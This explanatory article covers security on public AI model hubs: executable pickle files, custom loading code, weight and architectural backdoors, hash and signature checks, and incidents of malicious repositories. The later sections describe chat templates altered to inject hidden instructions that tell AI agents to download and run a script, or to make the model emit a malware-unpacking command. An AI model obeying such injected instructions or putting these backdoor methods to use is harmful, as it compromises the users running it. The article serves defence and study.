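# Security checks on public AI model hubs: file integrity, code scanning and hidden backdoors

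## What a published model contains and what can be wrong with it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Training a capable model from scratch can take weeks on many processors, so many people start with one that someone else has trained. They download it from a model hub, a public site where people publish models (an older or smaller collection is called a model zoo). They then use the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a new task.

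The best-known hub belongs to Hugging Face, a company that also maintains much of the software people use to load models. Each published model is stored as a folder of files called a repository. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, compared with 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. Anyone, including an attacker, can open an account and upload a repository, and people downloading a model often have little to judge it by beyond a user name and a download count.

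### The files, and which of them run

A typical repository for a language model holds some or all of the following:

- The weights, which are the learned numbers and usually take up nearly all of the space. The computer does arithmetic with them. It does not execute them, unless the file format itself allows code.
- The model definition, which is the code or stored graph that says which operations the network performs and in what order. The computer executes it on every input.
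- The configuration, a short file of settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A library reads it and builds the network to match.
- Custom loading code, meaning Python files that the publisher wrote and that run on the downloader's machine when the model loads. The model definition is often among them.
- The chat template, which turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model receives. It can contain conditions and loops, and the software works through them each time the user sends a message.

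According to Hugging Face's guide *Loading models*, the company's Transformers library reads the settings from the configuration, uses the modeling code to build a network with random weights, and then replaces those with the published weights. For a well-known design, the modeling code comes with the library, so the publisher has to supply only weights and settings. A settings file can't describe a new kind of layer that the library doesn't contain, so the publisher of such a design ships Python code along with the weights.

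Transformers runs that code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The library then downloads the publisher's Python files and imports them. They run with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine, so they can read the user's files or open a network connection. Siddiq and colleagues in one place list "true" among the defaults that users rely on, but according to Hugging Face's own guide, the user has to set it. The guide also advises users to specify an exact revision of the repository so that the publisher cannot change the code between loads.

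Only a small share of models include custom code that can run on loading. On Hugging Face, 36,697 repositories (1.74%) contained such code, while on ModelScope the share was 4.65%. On PyTorch Hub, a list of models that load straight from the code-sharing site GitHub, all 26 did. These figures count all repositories with such code, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, one of the most prominent open language models of 2025.

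### File formats

Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, long used it by default for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls the function with arguments taken from the file. The file cannot contain the body of a new function, but it can name `exec`, a built-in function that runs text as code, and supply the text. An attacker can therefore make a file that runs harmful code when someone opens it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the risk with a harmless added instruction that prints a message before Python loads the data as usual.

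Python's *pickle* documentation opens with a warning never to load pickle data from an untrusted source. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files contained malicious code that set up web shells, which let an outsider control a machine. The ReversingLabs researcher thought they looked more like a test of a method than a live attack. PyTorch now has a restricted mode that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple types, but ordinary pickle files remain common. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), which promotes a tool for scanning these files, calls their use by the major frameworks pervasive.

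Hugging Face designed safetensors as the replacement. According to its technical documentation, *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array of numbers with its type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers, so there is nowhere to put a function call. In 2023 Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* presents the result as grounds for making the format standard. The auditors' report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), lists no findings of high severity and three of medium severity. One notable finding was that the library did not check the header well enough against the size of the data. Transformers now uses the safetensors file whenever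 a repository has one. PyTorch's *Safetensors* records that Hugging Face handed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026.

However, the library does not check the values of the weights, so a safetensors file can be valid even if its weights make the network misbehave.

GGUF is a file format from the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. A single GGUF file holds the weights and metadata (settings, vocabulary and usually the chat template). It contains no pickle data, and llama.cpp supplies the model definition from its own code. However, the template still comes from the publisher, and an altered template can insert text into a conversation that the user never typed.

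A format that stores data and no Python code is much safer, but the software that reads the file can still have flaws that let an attacker run code of their choice. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six such flaws in Keras, another framework, and Skops, a loader for a different library. Keras describes a network in a plain settings file and has a "safe mode" for loading it. The researchers wrote a settings file in which one of the network's layers was `subprocess.run`, Python's function for starting other programs. Keras accepted it and ran their command during loading. After the developers restricted what a settings file could import, the researchers found a way round the restriction.

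They add that files containing only weights "merely shift the trust problem", because the user must still get the model definition from somewhere. Some formats store that definition as a graph. ONNX, which many frameworks can read, holds the weights together with a list of operations drawn from a fixed set. An ONNX file therefore contains no Python, but it still specifies each calculation the computer will perform.

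### Backdoors and malware

A backdoor, also called a neural Trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern in an image or a particular word. In *BadNets*, the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a network that found American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

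The researchers tampered with the training data. They copied training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the original and altered images together. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. It classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

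A backdoored network passes ordinary validation. In the paper, a user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-back test images reaches a set threshold. The attacker wants a wrong answer on every input that contains the trigger. If none of the test images contains it, the accuracy score doesn't measure how the network behaves when the trigger appears, however many images the user tests.

The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A tester with a copy of the same network without the backdoor might have noticed the drop. People who download a model seldom have such a copy, and lower accuracy is not a reliable sign of the attack, since with a flower as the trigger the overall average was slightly higher than the backdoor-free network's.

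Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a counterpart without the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network's score dropped to 61.6%, while the counterpart's dropped only to 70.2%.

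The traffic-sign network contains a weight backdoor, meaning a backdoor in the learned numbers. Gu and colleagues assumed that the user fixes the network's design and the attacker can return only the weights. They noted that the attack would be simpler without this restriction, because the attacker could add a second small network to detect the trigger and override the first. The restriction often doesn't apply on a hub, where a publisher may also supply the model definition, and a backdoor in the definition is called an architectural backdoor. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that resetting all the weights and retraining on clean data nearly eliminates a backdoor like the traffic-sign one, but an architectural backdoor can survive because its extra path through the network is still there.

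Malware, unlike a backdoor, is ordinary malicious code that attacks the computer, for instance by stealing passwords. The model it comes with may still answer every question correctly. A backdoored model may do nothing to the computer beyond arithmetic, and its answers cause the harm. Malware needs a way to execute, such as a pickle file, custom loading code or a flaw in the loader. An architectural backdoor needs a model definition that the publisher controls, either in Python or as a stored graph. A weight backdoor needs only the weights, so it can be stored in every format described above.

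### Four questions in the word "safe"

People who write about models use "safe" in a narrow sense, sometimes without saying so. The safetensors documentation defines it as whether one can use a randomly downloaded file and expect it not to run arbitrary code. Keras's safe mode is also meant to prevent this. Hugging Face marks a file "Safe" when its scanners find no malware, suspicious imports or leaked passwords. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that this language leads them to trust settings that the researchers had just broken. A reader who also takes "safe" to mean that the model is reliable is inferring how the network behaves from how its file loads.

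It helps to ask four questions separately.

| Question | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Is this the file that was published? | Compare its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with a value from a trusted place |
| Who published it? | Verify a signature, a cryptographic statement that the holder of a given key or identity vouches for the file |
| Does loading it run hostile code? | Prefer formats without code, read any custom code, and run a model-file scanner, which searches for malware |
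| Does the model behave as claimed on every input? | Test it on held-back data and run a backdoor detector, which looks for signs of a backdoor; neither covers every input |

Suppose a reputable laboratory fine-tunes the backdoored traffic-sign network on its own clean data, without knowing about the yellow-square trigger, and publishes the result as a signed safetensors file. The hash matches, the signature is genuine and loading the file runs no malicious code, but the model still fails when the trigger appears. The signature only shows where the file came from. Hugging Face likewise cautions that signed uploads on its hub guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

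A harmless file can also fail the hash check. If a publisher fixes a typo in the metadata and forgets to update the hash on the web page, the file no longer matches the hash, although every weight is the same. Gu and colleagues found a mismatch in the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection at the time, and guessed that the owner had updated the model without updating its hash. A mismatch is a good reason not to load a file until somebody has explained it, but it does not show that anyone attacked the model.

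An attacker can also pair a clean model with a malicious loader, an attack that Siddiq and colleagues describe as a malicious fork. The attacker copies a good model, leaves the weights unchanged, adds a payload to the custom code and publishes the result under a new name as an improved version. The weights file has the same hash as the original, and the attacker can validly sign the repository with their own key. The network gives the right answers and has no trigger, so it would pass an accuracy test. But the user has to load the model with `trust_remote_code` on to run that test, and the payload runs before the test produces its first score.

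## Hashes and signatures: what they prove about a model file

A malicious fork can pass both a hash check and a signature check even when both work correctly. Each check compares the download with published information, so what the user learns depends on who published that information and who else could have changed it.

### Checking a hash

SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a string of 64 characters whether the file is a one-line configuration or 100 gigabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string as an existing one.

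To check a download, the user computes its hash and compares it with the value the publisher posted. If the two match, the downloaded file is identical to the one used to compute the posted value. This rules out damage during the download and tampering by an attacker who can replace the file but can't edit the posted value, such as someone who has broken into a storage server when the hash is posted on a different site.

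A hash check doesn't protect users against an attacker who can change both the model file and its published hash. The attacker can upload a backdoored file and post its hash, and every later download will match. The check protects users only if they get the hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as a printed paper or a note a colleague made before the attack.

### The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017

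In the same paper as their traffic-sign attack, Gu and colleagues examined how this worked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models. It offered 39 models, mostly for recognising images of things such as flowers, faces and types of car. The zoo was an editable wiki page. A typical entry linked to a gist, a small text page on GitHub, which gave the model's name, an address for downloading the weights and a hash made with SHA-1, an older hash function. Owners usually kept the weights on another server because the files were often too large for GitHub.

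The easiest attack was to edit the wiki. An attacker could add a backdoored model, or change the link in an existing entry to point to their own gist, with a correct hash for the backdoored file. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file on its way to the user if the server used unencrypted HTTP. In either case, the file would no longer match the hash in the gist, and a user who checked the hash would notice.

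Caffe's download script did compare the hash, which the researchers found encouraging. However, 22 of the linked gists listed no hash, so the script could not check those models, and people who downloaded weights by hand could skip the check. The researchers also found that the file for one popular model, Network in Network, did not match the hash in its gist. The gist had 49 stars (GitHub users star pages they like or want to find again), but none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

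The gist's revision history showed that the hash had changed once, but neither the old value nor the new one matched the file on offer. The researchers attributed this mismatch to a forgotten update and concluded that people would be unlikely to notice tampering even if the hash no longer matched. One model is weak evidence of how users behave in general, but anyone who ran the official script on that gist should have seen the mismatch, and nobody had mentioned it in the comments.

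*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, later cited the same case as a hash mismatch "indicating tampering". This is wrong, because the original paper reports no sign of tampering and gives the innocent explanation in a footnote. The error could easily have spread, because the catalogue was meant for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, and it reports that Microsoft used it to change the development process across the whole organisation. A mismatch is also weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, since an attacker who took the easy route through the wiki would have posted a matching hash.

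People had also written scripts to convert Caffe models, including those from the zoo, into files for TensorFlow, Keras, Apple's Core ML and several other frameworks. A converted file has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so anyone who received only the converted copy could not check it against the owner's hash. Gu and colleagues recommended that model repositories require digital signatures.

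### Checking a signature

A signature can reveal a changed file even when the attacker controls both the web page and the server. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes the core of the method: the software hashes the content and then signs the short result, because signing many gigabytes directly would be impractical. For a model with several files, the process goes like this:

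1. The publisher generates two linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the publisher keeps it secret. The public key can only check them, so anyone may have it.
2. The publisher computes the hash of each file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key and releases the signature with the files.
4. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.

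An attacker who swaps a file now has to change the manifest too, and needs the publisher's private key to sign the new manifest as the publisher. An attacker without that key can still sign with a different one. This signature will pass the check if the user takes the public key from the same page as the model, because the attacker can replace that key too. The user therefore has to learn from another source which key belongs to the publisher.

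Long-lived signing keys are hard to manage because people lose them, let them expire or forget to publish them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a free signing system for open-source software, instead uses short-lived keys tied to a login identity and records signatures in a public log. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The publisher signs the model and can then discard the key. A user can later check that the signature came from, say, a particular laboratory's release address, without keeping a copy of any publisher's key.

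The user still has to specify whose signature to expect. If the software accepts any valid Sigstore signature, an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and pass the check. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher, but the signature appears in the public log, where the real owner may notice it.

The table below compares a hash posted beside the file with a signature that covers every file and that the user checks against the right identity.

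| What the attacker does | Posted hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the file on a storage server or in transit | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| Edits the web page as well as the file | Fails | Reveals the change |
| Takes over the publisher's account and signing key | Fails | Fails, although a public log may expose the theft later |
| Publishes a lookalike under another name | Fails | Helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect |
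| Puts a backdoor in the model before an honest publisher signs it | Fails | Fails |

The last row covers the reputable laboratory that unknowingly signs a backdoored traffic-sign network. Proofs that a publisher trained a model honestly would be a much stronger guarantee, and researchers study them separately.

### What model signatures cover

The two most important signing schemes for models are Sigstore Model Signing, which grew out of work at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and the one NVIDIA uses in NGC, its catalogue of models and software. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), both sign a manifest of the released files' hashes and tie it to the publisher's identity. The manifest can include any file in the repository, so a publisher can protect the chat template and loading code as well as the weights.

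*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes it as common practice for publishers to sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights or a packaged program, and tests an attack on templates under those conditions. People often add or edit templates and settings after signing, so the signature doesn't cover these files and an attacker can change them without invalidating it. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it when running the model. The paper describes this as rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and settings as files that anyone may need to adjust.

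Many people also never run the file that the laboratory signed. They run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Most of these copies are GGUF files, usually made by someone who didn't train the model. A quantized copy's bytes differ from the original's, so the laboratory's signature doesn't apply to it.

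The maker of the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that this proves only who made it. To show that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantization from the original weights and get a file with the same hash. Liu and Tsai write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and T is the conversion. W stands for the original weights, θ for the recipe that sets the precision of each array, and C for calibration data that shows which weights matter most. M covers the remaining parts, such as the vocabulary and the chat template, and E is the environment, meaning the software version, the compiler and the type of processor.

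The environment matters because different builds of the software can round numbers differently. Some builds multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once, while others round after each step, so the results can differ in the last digit. The quantizer searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and that small difference can change which scale it picks. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same weights and get files with different hashes.

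Liu and Tsai checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository, they searched the file header and the model's web page for everything a stranger would need to recreate the file. None of the 198 recorded the full environment, so a third party could not verify any of the files from the recorded inputs. By comparison, automated tests can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, byte for byte.

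The zero overstates the problem. The GGUF format has no field for the environment, as the paper acknowledges, so no repository could have passed that part of the test from the file alone. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate 4-bit files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. With only the information on the model pages, they reproduced none. The publishers had left out the right rounding setting and, for some models, the precision recipe for each array. After Liu and Tsai supplied these, seven of eight target files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

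An approximate comparison would not be enough. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could make small random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the differences caused by normal rounding. A change aimed at one part of the network also escaped their statistical test. They recommend requiring an exact match, and found a compiler setting that gave the same output on every platform they tried, with almost no loss of quality. An exact match shows only that the file is a faithful conversion of the original weights. If those weights contain a backdoor designed to appear after quantization, an untampered conversion will reproduce it.

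### How many publishers sign

Hugging Face stores repositories with git, a system for tracking changes. Each saved change is called a commit, and a user can sign commits with a personal key. The user gives the matching public key to Hugging Face, which then marks commits with valid signatures as verified.

Very few commits on Hugging Face were signed in 2023, the latest year with a detailed count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covers about 100,000 Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits each. These repositories received 2.02 million commits that year, about 1,240 of them signed. Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid, about one for every 6,800 commits.

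The researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them for the study. Without those keys, a downloader could see the hub's "verified" mark but usually couldn't check the signature independently. The mark gives little protection against someone who has gained control of the hub, since that person could change both the file and the mark.

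The study's other figures suggest that publishers are far more likely to sign files when a registry requires it. On Maven Central, a registry of Java software that requires signatures, publishers had signed 97.1% of the files released in 2023. The figure was 1.0% on Docker Hub and 0.2% on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which dropped support for signatures in May of that year. The researchers conjecture that only a requirement produces a rate like Maven Central's.

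Maven Central required signatures, but only 72.9% of those on it in 2023 were valid. Almost all the failures came from problems with keys, such as keys that had expired or that the researchers could not find on any public server. Only 0.2% of signatures were themselves bad. As with the hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, a failed check was usually a result of poor maintenance. Users who see many such failures may stop taking them seriously and overlook the rare serious one.

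More recent counts cover ordinary code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of nearly 400,000 commits that people had pushed themselves. The share was about a third when commits by bots and those GitHub signs automatically were included. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found a signature of some kind on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. Programmers therefore sign far more often than people who published models did in 2023, but they still sign only a minority of commits.

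The 2023 figures for models may understate signing today. They include only signed commits, so they would leave out separate Sigstore signatures that publishers add to a repository. A signature offers no protection if nobody checks it, and none of these studies measured how many downloaders do so before they load a model.

### Impersonation

A valid signature doesn't help a user who trusts the wrong publisher. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the genuine repository was openai/privacy-filter. Soon afterwards another account published Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Users could tell the two publishers apart by the account name, which comes before the slash in a Hugging Face address.

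The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake on 7 May. The company's report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes a model page copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker had named the malicious function to suggest that it verified a checksum, a hash used to check a file.

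The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count therefore doesn't measure how many people ran the malware. The case also shows how easily an attacker can fake the popularity that many users rely on when choosing a model.

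As with a malicious fork, hashes and signatures would not have exposed this fake to a user who had already accepted its name. A signature would have helped only a user who insisted on one from OpenAI, which requires OpenAI to sign its releases and users to know that it does.

A similar campaign began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a news article in Russian, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known family of language models. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors. The most popular fake contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. It had 28,412 downloads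 by 28 October, though the researchers warn that this is not a count of infected servers.

Removing the accounts brought only a short pause. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope took down the first group after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. In November 2026, another attacker returned under a new name about five hours after their fake Llama model was discovered, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day. Replacing an account name takes almost no effort, so a signature from an unknown account gives a user very little reason to trust a file.

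### Pinning a revision

Even a user who has found the right repository and checked its files may get different files next time. By default, the Transformers library loads the latest version from the repository's main branch, which the publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's password, can change at any time.

Pinning means asking for one exact version. Every git commit has an identifier, which is a hash of the files in the repository, the previous commit's identifier and details such as the date. In place of a very large file, git stores a small text file containing the large file's SHA-256 hash, so the identifier also depends on the weights. If a publisher changes one word of a chat template, the new version gets a new identifier, and a user who has pinned the old identifier still receives the old template.

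In Transformers, the user pins a model by passing the full commit identifier as the `revision` setting. The setting also accepts a branch or tag name (a tag is a label such as "v1.0"), but neither fixes the version, because the publisher can move it to another commit. If the custom code comes from a different repository than the weights, the user has to pin it separately with `code_revision`.

Pinning is useful against a publisher who turns malicious later. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes GGUF models whose publisher altered the chat template after people had already downloaded them. The earlier copies contained the hidden malware but lacked the instruction that triggered it. A user who had pinned the earlier version would not have received the altered template, but would still have had the malware on disk, because a pin preserves everything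 in the chosen version. Pinning also blocks later fixes, so the user has to review each new version and update the pin by hand.

A pin doesn't cover what the code downloads when it runs. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository fetched its commands from a public site for sharing text, which let the attacker change the malware without touching the repository. A user who had pinned that repository would have seen the same commit identifier and file hashes each time, even if the commands had changed.

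## What the main hubs check today

In 2017, the Caffe Model Zoo had an open wiki and optional hashes, and it left nearly all the checking to the people who downloaded its models. Hugging Face now scans uploads for malware, but several smaller hubs take almost no security precautions. Hubs differ in who may publish, what they scan, whether they block a bad file or only label it, and what they tell the user.

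### Five hubs compared

Siddiq and colleagues compared five hubs that let a model's custom code run during loading: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, a set of computer-vision tools with a small model collection. They read each hub's documentation, policies and security notices. Where a hub's software was public, they also checked whether it enforced the written rules. Their results describe the hubs as of October 2025.

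| Hub | Who may publish | Check on upload | Effect of a finding | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Several automatic scanners | A label and a warning | Badges on files, and a banner about custom code |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None in its documentation | Not applicable | A warning about custom code, after the download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None in its documentation | Not applicable | General community guidelines |
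| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None in its documentation | Not applicable | A prompt asking whether to trust the code |
| OpenMMLab | Anyone whose contribution the maintainers accept | Review by the maintainers | The maintainers can refuse the contribution | No warnings |

The entries for the smaller hubs may be wrong, because a hub could run an antivirus program without mentioning it or may have added checks after October 2025. Siddiq and colleagues state that ModelScope does no scanning, but their evidence is also that its documentation describes none.

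PyTorch Hub leaves users to decide whether to trust a repository's code. Its documentation warns that "models are programs", and the software prompts for confirmation before running the code. The hub's list of models is short and gained none between October 2022 and September 2025, so mass malicious uploads are not the main danger. But the owners of listed models can still change their code on GitHub, and the loading command also accepts unlisted GitHub repositories.

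ModelScope warns about custom code only after the user has downloaded the model. It does respond to complaints. In the autumn of 2026, for example, it took down some of the fake Qwen2 repositories.

OpenCSG is an example of a hub that grew without anyone checking what was added. In August 2024, 3,863 repositories with custom code appeared there, up from four in July. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the jump to a new function that copies repositories from other sites in bulk. Such a function copies malicious repositories along with good ones, and a copy can stay up after the original hub removes the repository.

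None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code from the rest of the computer while a model loads, so after a user agrees to run the code, the hub offers no further protection. Much therefore depends on whether users understand the warnings. In about 600 online discussions of the settings that permit custom code, the researchers found some people who believed that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read metadata, and others who confused it with pinning a revision. Hugging Face displays a prominent banner about the setting but puts no warning next to the sample code that users copy from a model's page.

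### What Hugging Face scans

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository for malware and starts a new scan at each commit, so it also checks files added after the first upload. The result can take a few minutes to appear, and until then the file has no badge. A failed scan also leaves the file without a badge, so users can't tell it from one that hasn't finished.

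Hugging Face uses several tools:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for known malware in files of any kind.
- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and flags dangerous ones.
- TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys that a publisher has uploaded by mistake. This mainly protects the publisher.
- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, scans model files.
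- A scanner from another security company, JFrog, also examines model files, and analyses any code it finds in them.
- VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many antivirus programs, has supplied reports since October 2025.

Hugging Face uses the JFrog scanner partly to reduce false alarms. According to its *Third-party scanner* page, code in weights files is not always malicious, so a tool that flagged all of it would often be wrong.

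VirusTotal (2025) announced its arrangement with Hugging Face on 23 October. Users see VirusTotal's result on a file's page before downloading the file and can follow a link to the full report. VirusTotal also said it was adding tools made for model files, including PickleScan, and developing a system that uses a language model to explain what code does.

Hugging Face says it scans every file, but it may skip large ones. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on an attack in November, reports that the company's documentation limits malware scanning to files under 2 GB. The documentation mentioned no limit in July, so the company may have changed the text in between. A 2 GB limit would exclude a large share of what people download from the hub. A language model with seven billion weights is about 3.5 GB even at four bits per weight, and publishers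 often store all of it in one file. Scripts and settings files would still be well under the limit.

None of these steps tests a model's behaviour for backdoors. The hub would have to run the model on many inputs and examine its answers, and Hugging Face's documentation describes no such test. If the backdoored traffic-sign network were saved as a safetensors file, the scanners would find nothing to flag. VirusTotal lists hidden backdoors among the dangers of shared models, but its announcement describes no test for them. A scanner could check a stored graph for suspicious structures without running it, but that would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

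The tools are also better suited to saved model files than to the Python code that publishers supply with them. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on the about 45,000 repositories with custom code, and found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. This doesn't show that the code was safe, because the tools mainly search saved files for hidden payloads. The researchers therefore left these results out and reported those of general code scanners instead. Attackers relied on ordinary scripts in both the fake Privacy Filter and the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models.

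### Labels and blocking

When a scan finds a suspicious file, Hugging Face labels it and adds a warning to the repository. Its documentation describes no automatic block on downloads. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again. This works well for an honest publisher who uploaded an infected file by accident, but an attacker has no reason to follow the advice. Even after the owner deletes the file, a user who has pinned an older commit can still receive it.

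Nono's *malicious-models-repo*, a repository apparently made to try out the scanners, shows what a visitor sees. In April 2025 a notice on its page reported six unsafe files, and the file list had the word "Unsafe" beside entries including a 298 MB GGUF file. For one tiny pickle file, the page also named the function that the file would import, `posix.system`, which runs a command on the user's machine. The page still listed the files and had the usual "Use this model" button. It also marked the upload as "verified" because the commit had a valid signature, but a hurried visitor could easily take the word as a judgement on the files.

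A repository that appeared to be an actual attack was also still public when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026, although Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two pickle files in the repository that ran shell commands as soon as PyTorch loaded them. In a controlled test, they collected information about the machine, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers.

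Labels help people who look at the page before downloading. Many users instead download a model by naming its repository in a line of Python, often copied from a tutorial or a colleague's program, and may never open the page where the label appears. An organisation can reduce this risk by checking a repository's scan results before letting staff or automated systems load the model, but it has to set up that check itself.

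Hugging Face takes repositories down, but in the best-documented cases outsiders found the problem first. For example, the fake Privacy Filter reached the trending list despite scanning on upload, and Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer found it.

Attackers can also use a hub simply to store malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign that the security company Bitdefender reported in January 2026. A fake security app for Android phones prompted victims to install an update, which it downloaded from a dataset repository on Hugging Face. The attackers chose the hub because security software is less likely to block a well-known site. They produced a slightly different version of the malware about every 15 minutes, so that the hash of a known version would not match the next one. The repository had received more than 6,000 commits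 in about 29 days.

Bitdefender argued that Hugging Face did not check uploads well enough. Hugging Face removed the files quickly after Bitdefender contacted it, but the attackers moved the campaign to another link with new icons and much the same code. The case suggests that frequent uploads of altered malware can get past the hub's antivirus scan for weeks. It provides little evidence about the safety of models, because victims did not have to load one.

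### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Finding what the hub's scanners miss requires searching the same files with a different tool. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, security researcher Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF models on 26 November. He published the scan through a project called Malspark. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories had GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two accounts. These repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

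One account, Mir2k, added Windows malware to the end of two GGUF model files. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that give the location of each array of weights. The loading software ignores anything after the last array, so both models loaded and ran as usual. Mir2k also used the chat template to instruct the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the malware if the user ran it. A safetensors file can't carry extra data in the same way, because its loader rejects a file that the listed arrays don't fill exactly. But publishers of safetensors models also supply chat templates, so the chat template part of the attack could work on them too.

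The other account, timdedid, relied on the template alone. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction for AI agents (programs in which a model can run commands) to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it would have done is not publicly known.

Cornelißen and Faisal both date the Mir2k uploads to 22 and 24 November and the change to the templates to 26 November. Users who had pinned an earlier revision would not have received the change. Because files can change after upload, it is sensible for Hugging Face to scan each commit, but this helps only if the scanner can recognise the harmful change.

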